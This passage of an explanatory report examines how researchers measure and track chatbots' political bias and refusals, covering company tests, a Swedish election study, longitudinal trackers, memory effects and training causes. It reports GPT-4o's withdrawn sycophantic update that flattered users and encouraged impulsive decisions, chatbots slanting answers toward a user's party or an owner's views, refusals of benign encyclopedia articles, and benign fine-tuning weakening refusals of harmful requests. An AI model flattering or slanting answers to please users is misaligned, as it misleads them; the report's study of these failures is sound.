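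OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 is political, up to 1% of political responses could be biased under this estimate. At the estimated rate, a billion responses could include up to 100,000 biased ones.

### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) set a different standard, that a model should help both sides equally well. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, and Anthropic has also run it on its 2026 models. One pair might ask for an essay in favor of each party's healthcare policy. A model scores poorly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also recorded how often the answers acknowledged opposing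 views and how often the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

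Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because Anthropic ran it without a system prompt. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, the consumer site's system prompt raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 9.5 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and either Claude model here. But Gemini scored highest without a system prompt.

The choice of judge seems to have had a limited effect on the results. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of sampled pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. This makes it unlikely that Sonnet 4.5's grades simply favored Claude models, though two judge models can share the same bias. Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions, so others can rerun the test.

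Grok 4 came second on Anthropic's test four months after the Times recorded Grok's July shift. The two results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still take one side when a user asks for its opinion. Anthropic's test mostly measures how evenly a model handles requests from each side, while political questionnaires measure the opinions it gives.

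Claude's score on the consumer site has since risen to 99% for Sonnet 5.5. Part of that rise may come from changes to the site's system prompt, which Anthropic revises regularly. Sonnet 5.5 also scored higher than Sonnet 5 when neither had a system prompt, which is better evidence that the model itself changed.

Neither company's post mentions the US order, and Anthropic's effort began well before it. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a list of character traits, including answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". It has reported political bias for each new model since February 2025.

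### Six models in a Swedish election

Most of these tests use American questions. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*) tested six models on Swedish politics before the parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular online voter guides and added 10 of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or an Instagram caption, and wrote a neutral, a favorable and an unfavorable version of each combination. This produced 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in all, which they sent through an API between 30 July and 12 August.

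A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each text on a scale from entirely in favor of the proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2). A model's score on a proposal is the average label for the neutrally worded prompts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favor, one mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, and refused three times. Its score, leaving out the refusals, is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74, or −0.46. Human checks of the labels were unfinished when the study came out.

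| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

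The other models wrote in favor of both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. Models evidently tend to support whatever proposal they are asked to write about. Grok did so more than any other, producing mostly one-sided support on 50 of the 107 issues, so some of its high scores for tough policies may come from this habit. But the habit can't explain why Grok opposed a third legal gender or ranked the proposals differently from the other models. Grok's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, whose own average correlations were between 0.77 and 0.82.

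GPT differed in another way, by writing mostly balanced text on 77 issues. Its scores differed from other models' by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.35 for Grok. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) names Grok as the only model that stood out significantly, which is true of the direction of its answers but not of how far they were from other models'.

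All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates. The differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. The method also favors parties with mild positions. The voter guides score each party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 and never as zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would be closest to the party with the fewest strong positions. It would also be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and the actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. "Near the middle" here means that the models had no consistent party line, not that they shared a centrist party's views.

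Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links Grok's results to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The study covers only two weeks, so it can't show when Grok diverged, but the direction matches the July 2025 instructions and the Post's result on trans rights.

All the models usually followed explicit instructions, arguing for a proposal in 83–93% of cases when told to and against it in 97–99%. Their own tendencies mattered mainly when the user didn't specify a side. Requests for voting advice are even more open-ended, and the results there look less balanced. In April 2026, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reported that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tended to favor certain Danish parties when users asked whom to vote for.

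## July 2024 to October 2026: the same questions asked every week or every day

The Swedish study showed Grok's position in August 2026, but not when Grok had reached it. Researchers can date a change only if they were already asking the same questions before it happened. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) was one of the largest attempts to do this. Three later projects covered other subjects and services.

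| Study | Period | How often | What it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | July to November 2024 | Almost daily | Over 12,000 election questions, to 12 models |
| Dai and colleagues (AI Watchman) | Summer 2025 | About every two weeks | To repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics |
| *Changing Tunes* | 36 weeks | Weekly | 200 political questions, to models from three companies |
| Vasilyev | September and October 2026 | Twice a day | To score 55 government decisions and reforms, in five chatbot configurations |

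All four found changes, but it has been hard to tell whether these came from the chatbots, from chance, or from changes in the researchers' own equipment.

### Twelve models during the 2024 US election

Cen and colleagues wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they sent most of these every day to eight models without web access, a search-based model from Perplexity, and versions of three of the eight that they had connected to Google search. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports more than 16 million responses in total. The project cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

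The team separated questions whose answers should stay the same all season, such as the date of the election, from those whose answers might change with the news, such as who would win. A model without web access doesn't receive news, so a lasting change in its answers to either kind must come from something the company changed or from the way the researchers asked.

#### Measuring change as distance

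Most of the answers were free text, which is hard to compare across 113 days. Cen and colleagues therefore used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A small separate model turned each answer into 384 numbers, and answers with similar meanings got similar lists. The difference between two lists u and v is their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For each question, the team averaged a model's lists over the whole period and measured how far each day's answer was from that average. They did this only for the plain wording of each question, then averaged the distances over groups of questions. A sudden, lasting change in the answers usually appears as a step in the resulting line.

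This method can find a change without anyone deciding in advance what to look for, but it doesn't show what kind of change it was. The measured distance can jump when a model starts refusing or when it starts every answer with an apology, and it doesn't show whether a political shift was to the left or the right.

Comparing each day's answer with the average for the whole period also hides a change that comes exactly halfway through the study. Suppose a model gives one answer every day until a change and another every day afterward, and the two are 0.2 apart. If the change comes on 3 September, the later answer fills more of the period, so the average is closer to it and the distance from the average drops from about 0.08 to 0.03. If the change comes at the halfway point, in mid-September, both answers are equally far from the average and the distance stays at about 0.05. Comparing each day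 with the first week instead would avoid this.

#### Three steps, one with a known cause

The charts show steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last step appears only in GPT-4o's lines, because the team had requested that model by its general name, which switched from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one between 2 and 3 October. This shows that the distances can detect a real change of model.

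The step on 3 September appears in several Claude and GPT models at once, but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It is prominent in questions about predictions and exit polls, but not in questions about how the election works. Cen and colleagues could not find the cause, but they suggest that some of the changes they recorded may reflect companies adjusting safeguards after events such as debates.

The changes in wording were slight. When the team asked how the vote would divide by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had typically begun by saying an accurate prediction was not possible. After 3 September, it typically began with an apology and said it could not predict the result "with any certainty". It declined to give percentages in both periods, so a count of refusals would have shown no change.

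#### Did the measuring setup change?

The companies could have caused the step only if OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed something on the same day. The team had also requested two of the Claude models, 3 Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet, as dated snapshots, whose weights Anthropic says it keeps fixed. The companies could still have changed the software around the models, but it would be a coincidence if both did so on the same day.

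A change in the researchers' setup would explain the date more simply. The same software sent questions to all eight models without web access, with the same instruction to answer in 100 words or fewer. On 3 September the study also switched to a Perplexity model with a different name. That normally requires someone to edit the querying code, and they may have changed something else at the same time. Even a small change to a prompt can alter the phrasing of an answer while leaving its meaning much the same, and the answers here changed in that way.

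The search-equipped versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are further evidence, because they ran through different software and neither showed the step of 3 September. But Cen and colleagues say their limit on answer length could also explain such differences. To save money, they cut off every answer after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and many search-based answers had only restated the question by then. Those fragments all looked alike, which could have hidden a step.

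The same limit probably also made the search-equipped GPT-4o appear to change around 11 October. Its answers to both kinds of question shifted suddenly, and the number of unfinished answers rose at about the same time.

The main evidence against a fault in the setup is Gemini, which was tested with the same software and whose answers showed no sudden change. But Gemini's answers also varied the most from day to day, so a slight change in wording would have been harder to see. A fault in the setup still seems the more likely cause. The team also asked 32 questions a week on arithmetic, medicine and general knowledge. If those answers also changed on 3 September, new election safeguards could hardly be the reason.

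The step on 24 September is also unexplained. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it affected only questions whose answers might change with the news. When the team asked how voters would rate Kamala Harris, the model's comment on its estimate changed from "a net unfavorable rating" to "the challenges she faces in public perception". A day later, an answer in which the model had previously declined to speculate gained a sentence about how richer and poorer voters tend to vote. Cen and colleagues read the first change as a possible shift in how the model perceived Harris, but one reworded comment is weak evidence for that.

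#### Answers that varied without a step

The models' answers also fluctuated from day to day, even though the team had set randomness to zero for the models without web access. Some of this fluctuation could still have been random, although Cen and colleagues say the setting rules that out. In a 2025 study, Atıl and colleagues found that hosted models give different outputs to repeated queries even at zero, with accuracy varying by up to 15% between runs. Cen's team didn't repeat its queries within the same day, so it couldn't tell how much of the fluctuation was random.

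This also limits the study's comparison of how models described the candidates before and after Harris secured the nomination on 5 August. Biden's share of the scores fell on nearly every trait, from "honest" to "decisive". But the later period ran until 12 November, so it includes all three steps. The averages also mix models that could search the web with models that couldn't. The fall may partly reflect the news, new model versions or the setup.

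### AI Watchman and the repeated Wikipedia pages

Dai and colleagues used a narrower task in AI Watchman, which prompts a model to repeat a Wikipedia article and records whether it refuses. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and chose up to ten articles for each. That gave 3,121 different articles, or 3,774 entries counting each article once per topic.

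| System | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

The rates are low because encyclopedia articles rarely break any company's rules. They also depend on which runs the team counted. GPT-4.1's three dated runs in August and September gave 3.6%, 4.9% and 5.1%, and neither their average nor the September result matches the headline 3.9%. The first run covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries.

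#### Why GPT-5 refused less

GPT-5's lower rate may be mostly due to fewer refusals over the length of the text. It also fits OpenAI's account of its move away from outright refusals, and Dai and colleagues take it as confirmation. Text length was a stated reason in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the headline rates fall to about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Starting from GPT-4.1's September rate of 5.1% instead gives about 1.6% for that model.

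GPT-4.1 declined to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", calling it very long and sensitive, but it repeated more than 380 longer articles, so length may not fully explain its refusals. Even so, much of the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could come from GPT-5 copying out long texts more readily, which has little to do with a company's policy on social issues.

The biggest change in the data was in OpenAI's moderation filter. The older version, which the team dated to July 2024, flagged 12 of the 3,774 entries. The newer one flagged 90, mostly for violence. These included a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A company can therefore loosen its models while its filter becomes stricter.

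The newer filter also served as a check on AI Watchman. It flagged 89 or 90 entries in every complete run from June to September 2025. DeepSeek was nearly as steady, refusing only seven English-language articles on some dates but not others, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. If AI Watchman had caused GPT-4.1's fluctuations, the filter and DeepSeek would probably have fluctuated too.

#### Four pages about Israel

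Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues link the timing to the war in Gaza and ceasefire talks, and suggest that OpenAI may have responded to outside pressure. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise.

The topic has about ten articles, so the increase from 20% to 60% means that refusals rose from about two articles to about six. If four articles switched from answered to refused and none switched back, the paired test gives p = 2 × (1/2)^4, or 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance. The evidence is weaker still because the incomplete run of 18 August may have covered fewer than ten of these articles.

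The team also noticed this topic because it stood out among 421 topics. GPT-4.1 answered inconsistently on 173 of the 3,121 articles. If those 173 were scattered at random among topics of nine or ten articles each, there would be between a one-third and a one-half chance that at least one topic contained four or more of them. The real chance could be higher, because articles on the same subject resemble each other, or lower, because the answers would not all switch in the same direction.

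GPT-4.1 also refused more often overall in those two weeks, and many of its refusals cited length, so the refusals for articles on Israel may have been part of a wider change. The team reports no repeat runs for those articles. In 2026, Metaxa and Engler, one of whom worked on AI Watchman, wrote more cautiously that refusals "may have substantially increased".

#### Two pages about abortion

In the first days of September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. The whole increase came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-5's stated reasons were that they contained dangerous procedural details and medical instructions or dosages. The increase was not statistically significant (paired test, p = 0.5). Metaxa and Engler report that the rate was back to its usual level a week later.

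About a week after GPT-5's rise, GPT-4.1's rate on the same subject reached 30%, or three articles. The evidence is better here because the team repeated some of the prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 had only just begun to refuse the article "Abortion" in the regular runs, and it explicitly refused it in 88 of the 100 repeats. In the other 12, it neither openly refused nor repeated the text. If it had always explicitly refused at that rate, there would have been only about a 1.4% chance (0.12 × 0.12) of seeing no explicit refusal in either of the two complete earlier runs. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the team picked the article after GPT-4.1's response to it had changed. Still, a real change in GPT-4.1 is the best explanation for the result on that article.

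The repeat tests covered only GPT-4.1, so they don't confirm the rise in GPT-5's refusals. The timing is also imprecise. GPT-5's refusals are dated 2 September, a day before Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills, though they had already been debating it. AI Watchman dates each answer by when its batch finished, so GPT-5 may have refused earlier than that.

More repeats would settle many of these questions, but one full run of GPT-5 cost $150–210, so five runs would have cost $750–1,050 on each date. Repeating just the articles that had recently changed would be much cheaper, though the team would also need to repeat a random selection of those that hadn't.

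#### A refusal that became a different answer

AI Watchman's count can also miss important changes. In February 2025, before regular monitoring began, DeepSeek refused to repeat an article about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, though not in Russian. By April, it was producing its own text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues don't count such a reply as a refusal, so their measure would record an improvement, even though the user got a government's position instead of the article.

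### A small drift over 36 weeks

In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues tracked political answers for longer. Every week for 36 weeks, they asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions, which were based on real changes in regulation and covered 12 political topics. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right. The size of the shift varied by topic and model, and it often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also became less certain and hedged more.

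The rightward drift and the hedging may be the same change. In an invented example, 30 of 100 answers lean left (scored −1), 10 lean right (+1) and 60 are neutral (0), so the average is −0.20. If a fifth of the answers on each side become neutral, 24 lean left and 8 lean right. The average moves slightly right, to −0.16, although no new answers lean right. To tell the two apart, researchers need to count how many answers started to lean right and how many stopped leaning left.

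A link with new releases makes it likely that much of the drift came from companies replacing their models, not from random variation in one model. But it also means there were fewer independent changes than 36 weekly measurements suggest. If a company released three versions in that time, the study contains only two version changes for that company, however often it repeated the questions. A trend based on a few releases could easily reverse with the next one.

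A newer model may describe a regulation differently because its training data shows that the regulation has taken effect, while its predecessor's data covered only the proposal. Users would then read a different answer even if the model's political leaning had not changed. Also asking about old, settled disputes would help distinguish changes in leaning from the effects of newer data.

Despite these doubts, the result adds to the comparisons of ChatGPT versions. It covers three companies instead of one, and because the team asked every week, they can place a shift near a particular release. Liu and colleagues and Aksoy and colleagues also found a shift in the same direction, although greater hedging could have affected all three results.

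### Five chatbot configurations, twice a day

Vasilyev tested the consumer apps themselves from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Each chatbot scored the long-term effects of the presidential decisions from −5 to +5 and those of the invented reforms from 1 to 5, and gave a confidence rating and a short comment with each score. Every run used a new temporary chat.

Each day's second run used the same prompt and immediately followed the first, so the average gap between the two scores for each item measures same-day noise. If a chatbot is equally likely to answer +3 or +4 on some decision, two runs will differ by one point half the time, and the average gap will be 0.5 even though nothing has changed.

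By that standard, most of the chatbots were steady. Their answers differed between consecutive days, which Vasilyev attributes mainly to reordering the items, but the gap grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the time between runs increased from one day to 25. The exception was Mistral's chatbot, whose gap rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, with nearly all of the increase coming from a single day.

#### Three changes in one month

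The daily averages showed three changes that lasted several days or longer. The table compares each chatbot's usual or earlier answers with those it gave during or after the change. The size of a score is its distance from zero.

| Chatbot | Comment length, in characters | Size of scores for decisions | Confidence in those scores | Scores of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71 → 83 | Little change | Little change | 2.1% → 4.6% |
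| Mistral | 31 → 90 | 3.20 → 2.50 | 4.05 → 2.92 | – |
| Claude Opus 5, High effort | Little change | 2.80 → 2.04 | 3.16 → 2.68 | 0.3% → 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Max effort | Little change | 2.89 → 1.97 | 3.00 → 2.56 | 2.5% → 14.3% |

Mistral's change is the clearest. On 27 September the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The most visible signs were a renamed private mode and, a day later, a missing "Think" button. After the move, the comments were about three times as long and the scores were milder. On five of the eight measures Vasilyev compared, every daily value after the switch fell outside the earlier range. The new service was also more consistent, with same-day noise falling from 0.66 to 0.46.

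Mistral had said that the old Think mode used its Magistral reasoning models, but it doesn't say which model the new one uses. The change probably came from a new model or a new way of running one. Anyone who treated the whole month's answers as coming from one chatbot would have mistaken it for gradual drift.

When Vasilyev asked Sonnet 5 when its training data ended, it usually gave January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it gave August. On those days it also rated the reforms as less beneficial (3.41 instead of 3.67) and less disputed among experts (3.49 instead of 3.78). For one day in that period, 22 September, it gave January again and its comments returned to their usual length. A model's answers about its own training are unreliable, but this one changed along with the other answers, so Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same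 name. It was not the later Sonnet 5.5, which gave June 2026.

Opus 5 showed no such sign. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, comments containing words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became about twice as common, and its scores moved toward zero for every president. Results at the two effort settings rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.93), so the cause must be something they shared. Three of Opus's unusual days were also unusual for Sonnet, which could indicate a common cause at Anthropic, but the other days don't match.

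Opus's answers became less committal in both directions, which could easily have been mistaken for a political shift. Averaged over all the chatbots, the decisions of Obama (+2.65) and Biden (+2.04) scored well above zero, while those of Trump's first term (−0.67) and second term (−2.95) scored below it. Moving every score toward zero therefore lowers the Democrats' scores and raises Trump's. A study that compared only the averages for each party would have reported a move to the right.

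How often researchers ask also affects what they conclude. A weekly test on a randomly chosen day would have had about a 71% chance of landing on one of Opus's unusual days that week. It would probably have recorded a one-week jump, much like the one in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. A test every two weeks would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the episode.

#### What the daily scores leave out

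The study's biggest gap concerns refusals. When a chatbot declined to score the items or broke the required format, Vasilyev ran the prompt again in a new chat. This kept the dataset complete, but the scores come only from runs in which the chatbot complied, so they might not have changed even if a service had started refusing every other request.

The items and the wording also limit how far the results apply. Claude Opus 5 helped choose both the presidential decisions and the reforms, and the study used a single English prompt for each set. The changes in Sonnet and Opus may have been larger or smaller on ordinary questions, which don't require a numerical answer.

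### The users' own accounts

API requests and temporary chats keep a user's history from affecting the answers, which makes it easier to compare answers from different dates. But many people use ChatGPT with its memory turned on. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports an experiment that measured how much memory changes the answers.

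Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side) without being given the memory setting.

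Answers with memory on differed from those with memory off by 0.12 standard deviations more than two memory-off answers differed from each other by chance, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001). With memory on, answers also moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05), or roughly 0.08 points, the equivalent of one answer in 12 moving by one point. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized.

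The effect is small, CITP describes the analysis as preliminary, and the second result is less certain than the first. But an average over all users would hide most of an effect like this, because Democrats and Republicans receive slants in opposite directions. If OpenAI strengthened ChatGPT's memory so that the slant tripled, a tracker using clean accounts would find no change, and one that averaged over all users' accounts might find very little.

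CITP says that even with memory turned off, models often still have access to a user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the service. Comparing the two settings therefore measures the effect of memory, not of personalization as a whole.

The audit covers four days, so it can't show whether the slant has grown. If the researchers repeated it with the same people, ChatGPT would have more stored memories about them, which could also change its answers. Comparing answers with memory on and off would help, since a change in the service as a whole should affect both. If only the answers with memory on changed, either OpenAI could have altered how memory works or the users could have told ChatGPT more about themselves. Test accounts with a fixed, invented history could separate these two causes, provided the researchers could stop ChatGPT from adding the test questions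 to its memory.

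## Which changes were intended, and which were side effects

Repeated testing can show when a chatbot's answers changed, but not whether the company intended the change. A deliberate change to a system can also have effects the company didn't want.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes the company had made to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in about six weeks. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the program respond faster, accepting slightly weaker results. On 26 March, it tried to cut costs by clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug made Claude keep losing its earlier reasoning for the rest of the session. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less, which turned out to make the code worse.

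Anthropic made all three changes deliberately, but it expected only the first to reduce quality. Similarly, when an update makes a chatbot refuse more, the increase is intended only if the company wanted more refusals. The same applies to shifts in political leaning.

### Evidence of intent

An announcement made before a change is the best evidence that the company intended it, because the company can't have written the announcement to fit the result. But it is evidence only for the effects it names. OpenAI announced the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in advance but did not mention that the model would decline most opinion questions.

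Published changes to a model's instructions show what the company asked the model to do. They are less useful when the published record is incomplete, as Grok's was in July 2025.

When a company explains a change after it happens, it can reveal causes that outsiders could not find. But companies have a reason to describe an embarrassing change as an accident, so an explanation is more believable when it includes a damaging admission or details that others can check.

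If the old behavior returns when a company withdraws one change, that change was probably responsible. The reversal is weaker evidence about intent, because companies also withdraw changes they wanted. For example, when Anthropic lowered the reasoning setting in Claude Code, it told users and explained why, then reversed the change on 7 April because users preferred the old setting.

### Why timing is not enough

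AI Watchman recorded a rise in refusals on Israel and abortion while both subjects were in the news, but researchers can nearly always find some news to match a jump. Suppose a tracker follows 52 categories, as AI Watchman does, and each has a 2% chance of a meaningless jump in any run. The chance of at least one such jump per run is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65%. If the jump is in abortion, policing or immigration, a researcher will rarely have to look back more than a week for a related event.

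Companies also make many changes at once. Anthropic's three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like one broad decline. The company took more than a week to find the 26 March bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. An outsider matching complaints to dates would have had little chance of separating the causes.

Asking questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the news doesn't show whether a change was intended either. Cen and colleagues asked about the debate over certain issues "prior to 2024", but a new policy and a training accident would change the answers in the same way. Dai and colleagues accept that the changes they found could be due to chance or to other updates. They also suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on GPT-4.1 alone, which would explain why GPT-5 did not change with it, but an accident that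 affected only GPT-4.1 would explain that equally well.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented unintended change began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started sending ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, which everyone had by the next day. The new version was much more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

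OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that trying to make a chatbot useful and supportive can have unintended side effects. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

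#### What changed in training

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. In the first stage, the model learns from example answers written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The scores come from several reward signals that measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight it gives each.

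The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

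An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The user-feedback signal scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.755 | 0.56 |
| 45% | 0.665 | 0.68 |

If one change moves 15% of the weight to user feedback, the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one. But after three such changes, each moving 15%, the flattering answer scores higher, and training will favor it. A team that tested each change separately would have seen no problem.

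#### Why the tests missed it

The new version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

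The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, they will also tend to prefer a flattering version in a trial. The testers' impressions were the only check that didn't depend on what users liked or on a list of known problems.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates, test for sycophancy before release, and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for delay.

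OpenAI almost certainly didn't want this result. Its rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, it withdrew the update within days, and it admitted overriding its testers. The cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment in which it retrained the model without the new reward.

A similar fault could easily affect political scores. Models already shift their political answers toward what a user seems to believe, so a more agreeable version could move further left for one user and further right for another, even if the developer had not changed its policy on politics.

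### How examples set a model's stances

OpenAI says the GPT-4o update went wrong mainly in the reward stage. The earlier stage can also unintentionally change a model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through both stages.

At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. It answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Drift is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. A model whose neutral probability rises from 0.30 to 0.68 has drifted by 0.38.

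In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, each model learned from either WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. People usually use these sets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions.

The smallest Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.01 and the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. A company could therefore make a chatbot more or less neutral just by choosing different examples of helpful answers.

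The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two standard preference datasets. They conclude that this stage caused little or no drift.

That conclusion is a little too strong. In their results for three topics with one of these sets, the probability of a neutral stance fell by 0.05 to 0.24 under all three methods. With SimPO, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca had moved the Llama model on immigration. Preference training generally moved stances less than WildChat did, but the shifts were large enough for a tracker to detect.

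Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the standard preferences had little effect because the better and worse answers usually differed in style, not opinion. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer was marked as better, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left support unchanged, probably because this method penalizes the model for moving far from where it started. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

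Users may often have given a thumbs-up to agreeable answers and a thumbs-down to disagreeable ones. Training on those ratings would consistently push GPT-4o toward agreeable answers, which may help explain how a reward stage could change it so much.

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had no post-training and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released versions on several safety tests, including how often they refused harmless prompts that looked harmful. A change in Gemini's refusals may therefore come more from its example answers than from later training. The researchers warn that other companies' models may differ.

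### Harmless training data that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training but didn't test that explanation. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models.

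The harmless data came from five datasets, including general instructions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Cao and colleagues then sent each version 288 harmful requests. They counted a version as less safe if its compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's, and 84 of the 138 versions met that threshold.

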